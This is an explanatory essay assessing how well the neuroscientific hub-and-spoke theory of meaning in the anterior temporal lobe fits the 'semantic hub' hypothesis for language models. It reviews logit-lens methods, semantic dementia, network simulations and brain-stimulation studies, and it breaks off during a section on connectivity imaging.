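# How well the brain's hub-and-spoke theory of meaning fits language models

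## What is being compared, and how can the comparison be tested?

The hub-and-spoke theory is about how the human brain stores knowledge of meaning, such as what a dog is, what a knife is for, or what the word "jam" refers to. Neuroscientists proposed it in the 2000s and have been testing it since. In 2024, computer scientists borrowed its central idea to describe large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They argued that such a model also has a common space for meaning, where an English sentence, its Chinese translation and even a matching picture are close together. But "hub" is a loose term, so a brain and a language model could both have one without having much else in common.

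### The two claims

A person learns about dogs from how they look, how they bark, how their fur feels and the word "dog". According to the hub-and-spoke theory, separate regions of the brain (the spokes) each handle one kind of information, and all of them exchange signals with a single hub that combines the information into one representation of meaning. The hub is thought to be in the anterior temporal lobe (ATL), the front part of the temporal lobe on both sides of the brain. Much of the original motivation for the theory came from semantic dementia, a disease of the ATL in which patients lose the meaning of words, pictures, sounds and objects. In rival accounts without a hub, the specialised regions connect directly to one another, and a concept is only the pattern across them.

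The claim about language models comes from *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides a model's work into three stages: early layers map the input into a space of representations, middle layers compute in that space, and the last layers turn the result back into words or code. Wu and colleagues propose that the model uses one shared space for all kinds of input, rather than a separate region for each, so that inputs with the same meaning are near one another whatever their form. They also claim that in a model trained mostly on text in one language, words of that language anchor the shared space. For example, after an English-dominant model reads the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", its middle-layer representation should be closer to the English word "write" than to the Chinese word for writing. The first claim could be true without the second, since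 a model might have a shared space that isn't close to any particular language's words.

Wu and colleagues' work contains little neuroscience. They borrow the name "semantic hub", but all their experiments are on models. In their discussion, they observe that brains and language models both have limited resources, so "it is perhaps unsurprising that both systems make use of a semantic hub". MIT's news article *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025) goes further and likens a model's first layers to the brain's spokes. In the same article, Wu puts the resource argument more plainly, saying that languages share a great deal of factual and common-sense knowledge and a model "doesn't need to duplicate that knowledge". This is a decent reason to expect sharing in both systems, but a much weaker reason to expect the sharing to happen in one place or to break down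 in the same way under damage.

### Inside a language model

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's numbers, partly by drawing on the tokens before it, and the list as it stands after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step from one layer to the next as

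$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer adds. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $O$ with one row for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Those probabilities are the model's prediction of the next token.

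It helps to picture a hidden state as an arrow in a space with 1,600 dimensions. The usual measure of likeness between two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In spaces with many dimensions, a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret because unrelated sentences may score nearly as high. Wu and colleagues therefore test whether a Chinese sentence is closer to its English translation than to an English sentence with a different meaning.

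To find out which words a middle layer lies near, they use the logit lens, a trick that nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, described in a blog post. It applies the model's final step too early:

$$p(\cdot \mid h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(O\,h_\ell)$$

In practice, the hidden state is rescaled first. The output is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all its remaining layers. In GPT-2, these predictions often made sense well before the final layer. For example, where the text read "GPT-3, an autoregressive", the intermediate predictions for the word after "an" included "enormous" and "massive". To test the anchoring claim, Wu and colleagues compare the probabilities that the lens gives to the English word and the Chinese word.

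The lens works only if the middle layers write their information in the same coordinates as the last layer, which nothing guarantees. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, carry out exactly the same computation as GPT-2, and produce gibberish under the lens. On real models, the lens seems to work partially. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some words over others compared with the model's actual output, by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the bias between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family is 0.0068 bits.

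Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a shift $b_\ell$, and then applies the ordinary lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. According to the documentation of their software, *Tuned Lens*, the correction is necessary because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". Wu and colleagues used the ordinary lens. It needs no training, and they saw a risk of overfitting in the trained alternatives. That's a reasonable choice, but a middle layer that the ordinary lens cannot decode may still hold a shared space. This problem may affect their results for BLOOM, which they test in a larger size than the 560-million-parameter version for which Belrose and colleagues plot results.

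### Brain recordings, and how to compare them with a model

Researchers can't read hidden states directly from a living brain, so they usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity several seconds later. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes two or three millimetres across that each contain many neurons, and records one number per voxel every second or two. Speech runs at two or three words a second, so each number blends the responses to several words.

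An encoding model links these recordings to a language model. The researcher plays a story to a person in the scanner and runs the same story through the model, takes the hidden states from one layer, shifts them in time to allow for the lag, and looks for weights that turn them into the activity of a given voxel. With thousands of numbers in each hidden state and often only a few thousand scans, ordinary regression would mostly fit noise. Ridge regression holds the weights down with a penalty:

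$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \; \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The vector $y$ is the voxel's recorded activity, $X$ has one row of hidden-state numbers per scan, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the regression penalizes large weights. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on a part of the story that was not used to fit the regression. A score of 0 means the hidden states did not help predict the voxel's activity. Because the recordings are noisy, even an ideal model would score well below 1.

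Representational similarity analysis compares distances between items and involves no fitting of this kind. The researcher picks a set of items and measures how much the responses to each pair differ, once in the brain and once in the model, which gives two tables of distances. The tables correlate if the same pairs are close together, and the same pairs far apart, in both. Because only the distances are compared, no voxel has to correspond to any particular number in the model.

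### Shared coordinates and shared geometry

These methods test different kinds of similarity. Suppose, for example, that one system represents the meanings of three English words with two numbers each, and another does the same for their French translations.

| Meaning | English system | French system |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| cat | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| piano | (1, 5) | (−5, 1) |

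The French column is the English one rotated by 90 degrees, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. Rotation preserves distances, so in both systems dog and cat are 1 apart, dog and piano 5, and cat and piano about 4.2. But it changes the coordinates, so the English dog and the French dog have a cosine of 0, as if they were unrelated. The English piano and the French dog have a cosine of 0.90, and anyone who matched the two systems coordinate by coordinate would pair them.

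Two systems share coordinates if the same meaning produces nearly the same pattern in the same units, with no adjustment. They share geometry if the distances between meanings agree, even if the patterns match only after a rotation. The English and French systems above share geometry but not coordinates.

Earlier researchers had shown that separately trained models, of two languages or of text and images, could be aligned by a suitable transformation. Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the representations within a single model agree without one, and their cosine test and the logit lens both depend on this. The claim is meaningful because both languages pass through the same units of the same network. A similar claim about two people is harder to state because no voxel in one brain has an exact partner in another. Researchers either match brains roughly by anatomy or fit a mapping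 between them, and using a fitted mapping means giving up shared coordinates in the strict sense.

Representational similarity analysis compares geometry, so it would find a perfect match in the table above. An encoding model is a weaker test, because its regression can stretch some directions and discard others as well as undo a rotation. If the first number of every French word were set to zero, dog and cat would both become (0, 4), and piano would become (0, 1). Dog and cat would then be identical in the French system, but a regression from the English system would still predict the French values perfectly, because the one remaining number is the English system's first. A language model can therefore get a high brain score even if it organises meaning quite differently from the brain.

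### Six properties to test

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out a method in 1966 that can be used to sort the similarities between a brain and a language model from the differences. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which is the question of whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, which is part of the positive analogy, the known similarities. The moon has no atmosphere, unlike the Earth, which is part of the negative analogy, the known differences. Whether the moon has humans is part of the neutral analogy, which covers what is still unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

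Further work ideally moves everything out of the neutral group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron. Some differences hardly matter. The same article mentions a wooden scale model of an aeroplane, which has the right proportion of wing to tail although the real aeroplane is not made of wood. Brains consist of cells and language models of numbers, but for present purposes that difference also hardly matters.

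We can't judge an analogy just by adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an old counterexample about swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", but no one would conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Analogies that look strong can also fail. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, recalls that heat flows from hot regions to cold ones much as a fluid would, which led people to infer wrongly that heat is also a conserved substance. Norton finds that Hesse offers guidelines but no formula for weighing similarities against differences. The most useful guideline is that a shared property supports an inference if it helps to cause the thing inferred.

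For the hub comparison, the brain theory goes in the Earth's column and the language model goes in the moon's. Hesse's Earth column lists known facts, but neuroscientists still dispute parts of the hub-and-spoke theory, so a property can stay neutral because of doubt about either the brain or the model. Six properties cover most of the theory's claims.

1. One code for the same meaning across inputs. In the brain, the sight of a duck, its quack and the word "duck" should lead to similar activity in the hub. In a model, a sentence should lie closer to its translation than to unrelated text. For either system one has to ask whether the evidence bears on coordinates or only on geometry.

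2. A single place of convergence. The theory's supporters put it in the ATL, against rivals who propose several meeting points or none. The counterpart in a model would be a particular run of layers in which every kind of input comes together, as opposed to sharing that is spread thinly from bottom to top or that happens at different depths for different inputs.

3. Specialised spokes with two-way traffic. Each spoke handles one kind of information, and it both sends signals to the hub and receives them back. MIT's comparison of early layers to spokes covers the specialisation. Whether anything in a model corresponds to the return traffic is a separate matter.

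4. A code that belongs to no one modality or language. The brain's hub is supposed to be neutral between vision, sound and speech, and by extension between a bilingual person's two languages. Anchoring is the obvious point of contact here. The test is whether the shared space leans towards the dominant language, and whether anything similar happens in people.

5. Loss of meaning across all inputs when the hub is damaged. Semantic dementia is the model case. In a language model the corresponding experiment is ablation, in which researchers set chosen parts to zero and measure what the model can no longer do. Of the six, this property bears most directly on cause, because two recordings can look alike even if the system makes no use of what they have in common.

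6. A separate control system. What a person needs to know about a piano depends on whether they mean to play it or carry it upstairs. Neuroscientists attribute that selection to semantic control, a system distinct from the hub that stores the knowledge. To match it, a model would need parts that choose among the meanings in the shared space, and that researchers could damage without destroying the meanings themselves.

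## What does the hub-and-spoke theory say, and why would a brain need a hub?

### Semantic dementia

In 1975 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who were losing their knowledge of what things are because of a progressive brain disease now called semantic dementia. Lambon Ralph (2014) notes in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* that their perception, short-term memory and memory for everyday events remained good. On a drive through the countryside, a later patient was able to remind his wife where to turn, although they hadn't taken the route recently. He then pointed at the sheep in a field and asked her what they were.

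Patients with semantic dementia do badly whether they are tested with words, pictures, sounds, smells or touch, and their drawing, writing and use of objects suffer as well. People with word deafness, by contrast, can't understand a word they hear but, as Lambon Ralph points out, can give full information about the same thing after reading its name or seeing a picture of it. The knowledge itself seems to fade in semantic dementia, rather than one route to it failing as in word deafness.

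Patients keep many other abilities. Yee, Chrysikou and Thompson-Schill say that patients' speech is typically fluent and grammatical, although they have more and more trouble finding words. In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues add that patients know where they are and what day it is, see normally, and can repeat back as many digits as anyone else. Patients also still grasp simple quantities. Lambon Ralph attributes this to the parietal lobe, which is higher and further back than the ATL and is largely unaffected early in the disease.

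Within the knowledge that does fade, three factors predict what a patient will get wrong. Patients remember familiar things longer than unfamiliar ones, and typical members of a category longer than atypical ones, so they should remember a robin longer than an ostrich. They also keep general knowledge longer than specific knowledge. A patient may know that something is an animal after forgetting that it is a dog, and would have lost "poodle" earlier still. Familiarity and typicality are hard to separate because, as Rogers (2015) observes, atypical items also tend to be less familiar.

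Patients with semantic dementia often give a name that is correct but too general, such as "animal" for a dog, or use a common name for similar things, calling a pig, a goat and a sheep "dog". In *Semantic Cognition*, McClelland, Rogers and colleagues compare these patients with young children, who also overextend common names and think objects have properties they don't have. In semantic dementia, concepts that gradually became distinct in childhood blur together again.

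### From the disease to a hub

In the nineteenth century, the neurologists Meynert and Wernicke proposed a theory of concepts that needed no hub. They held that a concept is a set of sensory memories, spread across the brain, that activate one another. In Wernicke's example from 1900, memories of how a rose feels and looks become so closely linked that either can call up the whole concept. The theory implied that only damage to the whole brain could cause a general loss of concepts. Semantic dementia is a problem for this view because it causes a general loss of concepts even though the shrinkage centres on the ATLs.

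By 2007 the hub's proponents had argued that if all kinds of information meet in one region, damage there should impair every task that needs knowledge of meaning. This should hold whether the person sees the thing or hears its name, whether they answer by speaking or drawing, and whether the thing is a goat or a hammer. Semantic dementia fits this prediction closely, and its damage centres on the ATLs, so the proponents placed the hub there.

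The consistency of the errors supports the argument for a hub. Familiarity, typicality and specificity predict success across tasks that have little in common on the surface, such as naming a picture and matching a word to one. If the disease were destroying several separate stores, we might expect one patient to forget what a goat looks like but remember its bleat, and another patient to do the reverse. This reasoning has a gap, because familiar things might be more robust in every store, and separate stores would then lose much the same items in much the same order.

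The disease also spreads as it progresses, so the damage never has a clear boundary. Some researchers attribute the loss to damaged visual knowledge rather than a damaged hub. Hoffman, Jones and Lambon Ralph argue in *The degraded concept representation system in semantic dementia* that the hub is damaged first and the visual spoke later. A rival account, *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model*, models the disease without assigning concepts to any region in advance.

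In the theory, the spokes hold features, such as the look of a goat's horns and the sound of its bleat. The hub, in the ATL, holds no features. Its patterns of activity record which things are alike when all their features are considered together. A scallop and a prawn look and feel quite different, for example, but their patterns in the hub should be similar, which lets a person apply what they learn about one to the other. Lambon Ralph complains that critics have misread the theory as claiming that the ATL stores everything a person knows about a thing.

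Lambon Ralph expects the same amount of hub damage to impair performance more on tasks with words than on tasks with pictures, because the sound of the word "goat" gives no hint of what a goat is, whereas a picture at least shows that it has legs and a head. A patient who does somewhat better with pictures is therefore consistent with the theory, but a patient with severe damage to both ATLs whose knowledge was intact when tested with pictures would be evidence against it.

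### A working model

In 2004, Rogers and colleagues built a small neural network to show that a hub could behave this way. It has two spoke layers, one visual and one verbal, with a hub layer between them. Each visual unit stands for a visible property, such as being round or having limbs. Each verbal unit stands for a name or for something people say about an object, such as "can fly" or "lives in Africa". The hub units have no assigned meaning, and training determines what they do.

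Connections run in both directions between the hub and each spoke, and the hub units also connect to one another. The two spokes have no direct connection. Every unit has an activity between 0 and 1, which it updates again and again from the activity of the units connected to it:

$$a_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j - 2\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and subtracting 2 keeps a unit's activity low until it gets enough input. Signals travel both ways between the hub and the spokes, so each changes the other until the activity settles into a stable pattern.

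The researchers trained the network on 48 objects. On one trial they might switch on the visual units for an ostrich, let the activity spread for three time steps, remove the input and let the network run for two more. They then compared both spokes with the correct patterns for an ostrich and adjusted every connection slightly to reduce the error. On other trials they started from the name or the verbal description. After 400 passes through the training set, the network could produce an object's visual pattern, name and description when given any one of them.

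The objects were artificial, but their properties followed patterns in what people say and draw. The verbal patterns came from an earlier study in which 20 volunteers listed a total of 618 different properties for 62 things. Rogers and colleagues based the visual patterns on drawings by eight people. Fruits formed their own group in the verbal descriptions but were mixed in with man-made objects in the drawings. The trained hub put fruits in a separate group that was closer to the man-made objects than to the animals. Neither spoke had that arrangement, and nobody had specified it. It emerged because the network had to use the same hub for both kinds of information.

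To imitate semantic dementia, the researchers removed a growing share of the network's connections at random. They gave the damaged network an object's visual pattern and took the most active name unit as its answer if its activity was above 0.5. They compared the results with those of 15 patients who had tried to name 48 line drawings. Most patients were tested several times over a number of years, giving 57 sessions in all. The researchers divided these sessions into four groups by accuracy, which the network matched most closely when it had lost 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of its connections.

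The network's errors changed with severity much as the patients' did. Failures to give any name became more common, as did overly general names, though to a lesser degree. Wrong names from the right domain, such as "horse" for a zebra, rose at first and then fell. Names from the wrong domain were rare throughout.

Rogers and colleagues explain this by how the network settles. The hub patterns for zebra and horse are close together, separated only by a few details such as the stripes. To name a zebra, the network must reach a small region of the hub's space that belongs to zebras alone. Mild damage can make the network drift out of that region, leaving no name unit active enough to produce a name, or slide into the neighbouring pattern for a horse. With heavier damage, the differences between animals disappear and the network can't produce any specific name. "Animal" survives longer because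 it applies over a much larger region. This also explains why general knowledge outlasts specific knowledge, without assuming a separate store for each.

Every connection in the network begins or ends in the hub, so the network could lose meaning only through the hub. A loss that affects both spokes is therefore expected and gives the theory little support. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence, because Rogers and colleagues trained the network only to give correct answers, and the mistakes came from the arrangement it had learned.

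The 2004 network also handles each object in isolation. In *Concepts, Control, and Context*, Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph (2018) combined a hub with a buffer that lets earlier context influence the hub's state, so the network can treat "jam" differently after "traffic" than after "strawberry".

### Why one sense is not enough

A pear is a simpler example of why it helps to pool the senses. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026) point out in *Controlled Semantic Cognition* that a pear's shape is more like a light bulb's than an orange's, so shape alone is a poor guide for anyone looking for food. The features in this table are invented, and 1 means the object has the feature while 0 means it doesn't.

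| Sense | Invented feature | Pear | Light bulb | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Narrow neck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape | Rounded body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | Taller than it is wide | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Touch | Gives when squeezed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Touch | Feels like glass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Taste | Sweet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Taste | Juicy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smell | Fruity | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the three shape features, the pear and the light bulb are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1. The pear and the orange share only the rounded body, which gives $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. With all eight features the order reverses:

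$$\cos(\text{pear}, \text{bulb}) = \frac{3}{\sqrt{7}\,\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.57, \qquad \cos(\text{pear}, \text{orange}) = \frac{5}{\sqrt{7}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.85$$

The sums are easy because the table lists every feature at once, but in life we encounter the features separately. For example, Lambon Ralph notes that birds fly and lay eggs, but nobody sees a bird do both at once. Something in the brain has to recognise that these separate experiences concern the same kind of thing, and add them up.

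Features can also combine in ways that no sum will capture. Lambon Ralph compares concepts to baking: croissants and buttered crumpets can start from the same list of ingredients, so a cook needs a recipe as well. The mathematical version of the problem is short. Suppose the members of a category have feature A or feature B but never both, and things outside the category have both or neither. A system that connects features directly to the category gives A a weight $a$, gives B a weight $b$, and accepts anything whose total exceeds a threshold $t$. It would need

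$$a > t, \qquad b > t, \qquad a + b \le t, \qquad 0 \le t$$

The first two conditions give $a + b > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, it follows that $a + b > t$. This contradicts the third condition, so no choice of weights works. An extra layer solves the problem with one unit that responds only when A and B occur together and suppresses the category.

This is a good argument for an intermediate layer between the features and the concept, but it doesn't show that all the senses should share the same one. A brain could have one intermediate region for sight and sound, another for sight and touch, and so on, and each could solve problems like this.

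### Seven networks compared

Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph tested that possibility in *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition* (2021). They built seven networks, each with 60 hidden units and 3,132 trainable connections, and varied only the wiring. Some had direct connections between the senses and no hub. Others had a hub for each pair of senses, a single hub for all of them, or pair hubs that fed into a single hub. The hidden units formed either one layer of 60 or an outer layer of 42 and a deeper layer of 18. Two of the deep networks also had sparse shortcut connections that ran straight from the spokes to the deepest layer.

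Each network learned 16 invented concepts with 12 features in each of three artificial senses. The researchers designed the features to reproduce the pear problem. Within any one sense, the most obvious grouping of the concepts was misleading. The grouping that mattered most overall appeared only in features spread across all three senses.

After training, they used representational similarity analysis to compare each network's hidden layers with the full set of features. A score of 1 would mean the network had recovered the conceptual structure perfectly. They ran the whole experiment in two versions. In the first, a network received a concept's features in one sense and had to produce its features in all three. In the second, it also received a task signal, a simple stand-in for semantic control, and had to produce only the features the task required, as when a person names a picture without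 acting out what the object does.

The table gives each network's average gain in score over the network without a hub, calculated from the differences that Jackson and colleagues report.

| Wiring | Gain when all features are required | Gain when the task selects features |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections between senses | 0 | 0 |
| A hub for each pair of senses | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Single hub, one layer | 0.37 | 0.29 |
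| Single hub, two layers | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Single hub, two layers, shortcuts | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Pair hubs feeding a single hub | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Pair hubs feeding a single hub, shortcuts | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Pair hubs were better than no hub but clearly worse than a single one. Surprisingly, adding them to a network that already had a single hub made it perform worse. The researchers argue that a network finds structure common to all the senses only if information from all of them passes through the same units and connections. Pair hubs give the network easier routes, one from sight to sound and another from sight to touch, so training puts little pressure on it to use the hub that joins all three.

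All seven networks learned their tasks to the same standard, and the one with direct connections learned fastest. So a brain wouldn't need a hub just to get from the sight of a pear to the word "pear". A hub improves how the network represents concepts, which matters when the network has to extend what it knows. Jackson and colleagues also tested how well newly learned information carried over to other contexts, and the results agreed with the scores.

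Depth made no measurable difference in the first version of the experiment but a large difference in the second. When tasks vary, the network has to respond to the same pear in different ways at different times. If the hub is right next to the spokes, its pattern for a pear depends partly on the task. An extra layer in between shields the hub from these differences. But it also slows learning, because corrections have to travel through more layers to reach the connections that need changing. In the second version, this added about 9,200 passes through the training set. Shortcuts eliminated about 5,200 of those passes and improved the score, even though the network had only one in 24 of the possible shortcuts.

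Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga compare the shortcuts to the skip connections of deep neural networks. Language models also have skip connections, such as the $h_\ell$ that each layer carries forward in the equation from Belrose and colleagues. The comparison is loose because a skip connection passes on everything in a layer, while the shortcuts join particular pairs of units with strengths that the network learns.

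The comparison is a strong argument about design. The networks had equal resources, so the winner didn't win simply by being bigger, and the researchers ran each network 80 times. The comparison is less direct as evidence about the brain. The researchers built a world in which the most important structure ran across all the senses, then scored the networks on whether they had found it. A world where pairs of senses carried most of the useful structure might favour pair hubs. The networks are also tiny, and "deep" here means two hidden layers. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga stress that the winner was chosen without regard to its resemblance to the brain, yet still matches the broad layout of the brain's system for meaning. That is encouraging, but some resemblance was likely because the seven candidates came from existing theories of the brain.

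### A hub that varies from place to place

In the original theory, every part of the hub did the same job. In 2014, Lambon Ralph still listed a graded hub among the questions for future research, but by 2017 the theory's proponents had adopted it. In this version, what a patch of the ATL does depends on how strongly it connects to each spoke. A patch with strong connections to visual regions helps with all kinds of meaning but contributes a little more when the input is a picture, while a patch that connects about equally to every spoke contributes about equally for every kind of input.

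The revision comes partly from anatomy. The large bundles of nerve fibres that enter the ATL end in different but heavily overlapping areas, and dense local connections blend their signals further. Brain scans of healthy people show a matching gradient in how the ATL responds, with no sharp borders between areas. The centre of the hub appears to be on the lower outer surface, which responds strongly to meaning whether it comes from words, pictures or sounds. Towards the inner side, responses favour pictures and concrete words. Towards the top, they favour speech and abstract words. Responses both there and near the tip favour social concepts.

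The left and right ATLs also differ in degree. Damage to the left tends to cause more trouble finding names, and damage to the right more trouble recognising faces. But people with damage to only one side usually keep most of their knowledge of meaning, whereas damage to both is far more disabling. In computer models with a hub split into two connected halves, damage to both halves is also more disruptive than damage to one, even when the total amount of damage is the same. Proponents therefore treat the two ATLs as halves of one hub, each able to partly compensate for the other.

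A graded hub is more believable than a uniform one, but it is also harder to refute. The original theory would have had trouble explaining a part of the ATL that responded more to pictures than to words, whereas the revised theory predicts such preferences near the edge. The revised theory could still be refuted at the centre, where the preference should disappear and damage to both sides of the brain should affect every kind of input. By the same standard, a language model's shared space could favour one kind of input in some places and still be a hub in the revised sense, but a space that favoured the same kind throughout would have no counterpart to the neutral centre.

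## How strong is the evidence for a single hub in the anterior temporal lobe?

The comparison with language models can't be firmer than the brain theory it's based on. Semantic dementia is good evidence that the anterior temporal lobe (ATL) matters for meaning, but the disease damages a wide and growing area over several years. Researchers have since tested the theory on healthy people and surgical patients, in whom they can identify the area of cortex they are studying more precisely. Most of these experiments support an important role for the ATL, but few help establish whether it is the only hub, because an experiment on one region can't show that no other region does the same job.

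### Disrupting the hub and a spoke

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sends magnetic pulses through the skull from a coil held against the head. Ten minutes of slow pulses slightly impair the cortex under the coil for a short time. Researchers can therefore imitate very mild damage to several regions of a healthy volunteer's brain, one at a time.

Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2010), in *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, used TMS to compare three accounts of how the brain represents concepts. If concepts depend on specialised regions alone, disrupting the ATL should make no difference. If they depend on the ATL alone, and the specialised regions only carry information to and from it, disrupting one of those regions shouldn't affect some kinds of concept more than others. The hub-and-spoke theory predicts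 that disrupting the ATL will affect every kind of concept, while disrupting a specialised region, or spoke, will affect only the concepts that rely on its information.

For the spoke, the researchers chose a part of the left parietal lobe that deals with handling objects. How we handle things is much of what we know about scissors but almost none of what we know about giraffes. Nine volunteers named pictures and read numbers aloud, with and without ten minutes of stimulation. As a control, the researchers also stimulated the occipital pole, at the back of the brain. In the table, "no change" means no statistically reliable change in speed.

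| Region stimulated | Living things | Non-living things | Man-made, easy to handle | Man-made, hard to handle | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ATL | slower | slower | slower | slower | no change |
| Left parietal site | no change | slower | slower | no change | no change |
| Occipital pole | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |

This is the pattern the hub-and-spoke theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. With nine people, the test statistic has to reach about 2.31 to be significant, and the four ATL results for separate categories only just did, with values between 2.31 and 2.39. Stimulation had no reliable effect on errors. Picture naming was the only task that required meaning, so the slowing might partly reflect trouble finding words.

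Pobric and colleagues' results count against theories in which either the ATL or the spokes contribute nothing. The researchers conclude that their results rule out the other models, but a brain with several hubs, one of them in the ATL, could produce the same results. To test for that, they would have had to stimulate the other candidate hubs as well.

### Electrodes in the ATL

A coil outside the head can't directly stimulate the underside of the ATL, where many researchers now place the centre of the hub. Surgeons can reach it when they implant electrodes to plan an operation for epilepsy or a tumour. Shimotake, Matsumoto and colleagues studied six such patients in Japan for *Direct Exploration of the Role of the Ventral Anterior Temporal Lobe* (2014). When the patients named drawings, the electrodes picked up strong responses about 4 to 5 centimetres behind the tip of the temporal lobe,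 around the front of the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the lobe's underside.

When the researchers then passed a current through the same area, patients became slow or unable to name pictures, follow spoken commands or read words in kanji, Japanese characters whose reading depends more on knowing the word. They could usually still read words in kana, whose characters spell out sounds. One patient called a raccoon a "koala" and a sheep a "deer", errors similar to those made by people with semantic dementia. In two patients, stimulation slowed judgements about which words were synonyms, for both abstract and concrete words, but did not affect number judgements of similar difficulty.

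This is stronger evidence than the TMS study because the tasks differed so much in what patients saw, heard and had to do. It comes from only six people, though, and the researchers had to stop stimulation early in two of them because of pain or other symptoms.

An area could be necessary for these tasks without representing meaning itself. Chen, Shimotake and colleagues (2016), in *The ‘when’ and ‘where’ of semantic coding in the anterior temporal lobe*, tested this using representational similarity analysis. Ten patients named 100 drawings while electrodes recorded from the temporal lobe. From about 250 milliseconds after a drawing appeared, the similarity between activity patterns in the ventral (lower) ATL matched how similar the objects were in meaning, but not how similar the drawings looked or their names sounded. So the ventral ATL represents similarity in meaning, at least for pictures.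 Chen and colleagues did not test whether spoken words produce the same similarities in activity.

Supporters of the hub disagree about where its centre is. In *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, Jackson and colleagues discuss recordings that Tiesinga and others made in 2023 with electrodes 3.5 millimetres apart that reached the tip of the right temporal lobe. Patients watched short videos of a man or woman moving an object and judged the person's sex or the action. The researchers treat judging sex as the task that needs concepts, and the tip had the most electrodes that responded during that task. Signals travelled from the lower outer surface to the tip about 140 milliseconds after the video began, and stronger signals soon came back.

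Jackson and colleagues infer that information from the senses probably converges at the tip of the temporal lobe. But in eight brain-scanning studies, every peak in activity was at least 9 millimetres further back. Jackson and colleagues suggest that scanners blur out the tip's brief responses, which is plausible. However, the patients whose brain activity was recorded only watched videos, so the recordings don't show that information from sound or touch reaches the tip.

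In a harsher test, Kocsis, Jenison and colleagues (2023), in *Immediate neural impact and incomplete compensation after semantic hub disconnection*, recorded brain activity in two patients shortly before and after surgeons disconnected the left ATL. The patients listened to sentences such as "In New York there's the Central park", in which "bark" sometimes replaced the last word. Responses in auditory and frontal regions changed within minutes, although the surgeons had not touched those regions, and the rest of the network compensated only partly.

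The researchers take this as direct evidence for a hub. I am more cautious, because disconnecting any well-connected region might disturb the regions connected to it, and there was no comparison operation. Two months later, both patients still scored 98% or better when the sentence and its last word agreed.

Losing one ATL in epilepsy surgery does impair semantic memory, although critics of the hub theory have long claimed otherwise. *Semantic Processing Impairment in Patients with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (2015) repeats their claim that these patients show no significant change. In *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Semantic Memory*, Rice, Caswell and colleagues (2018) tested 40 patients after surgery on the left or right side. Both groups had trouble with naming, understanding words, and recognising objects and famous faces. The hub theory explains why the impairment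 isn't worse by proposing that the left and right ATLs work together.

### Where the connections converge

A hub's connections should reflect all of its spokes. In *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes* (2019), Bajada, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues used diffusion imaging, which estimates the paths of nerve fibres from how water moves along them. In 24 people, they traced 10,000 possible paths from each point in the temporal lobe, giving each point a profile of where in the brain it connects. They measured the cosine similarity between each pair of profiles and mapped the points in three dimensions, with similar profiles close together.

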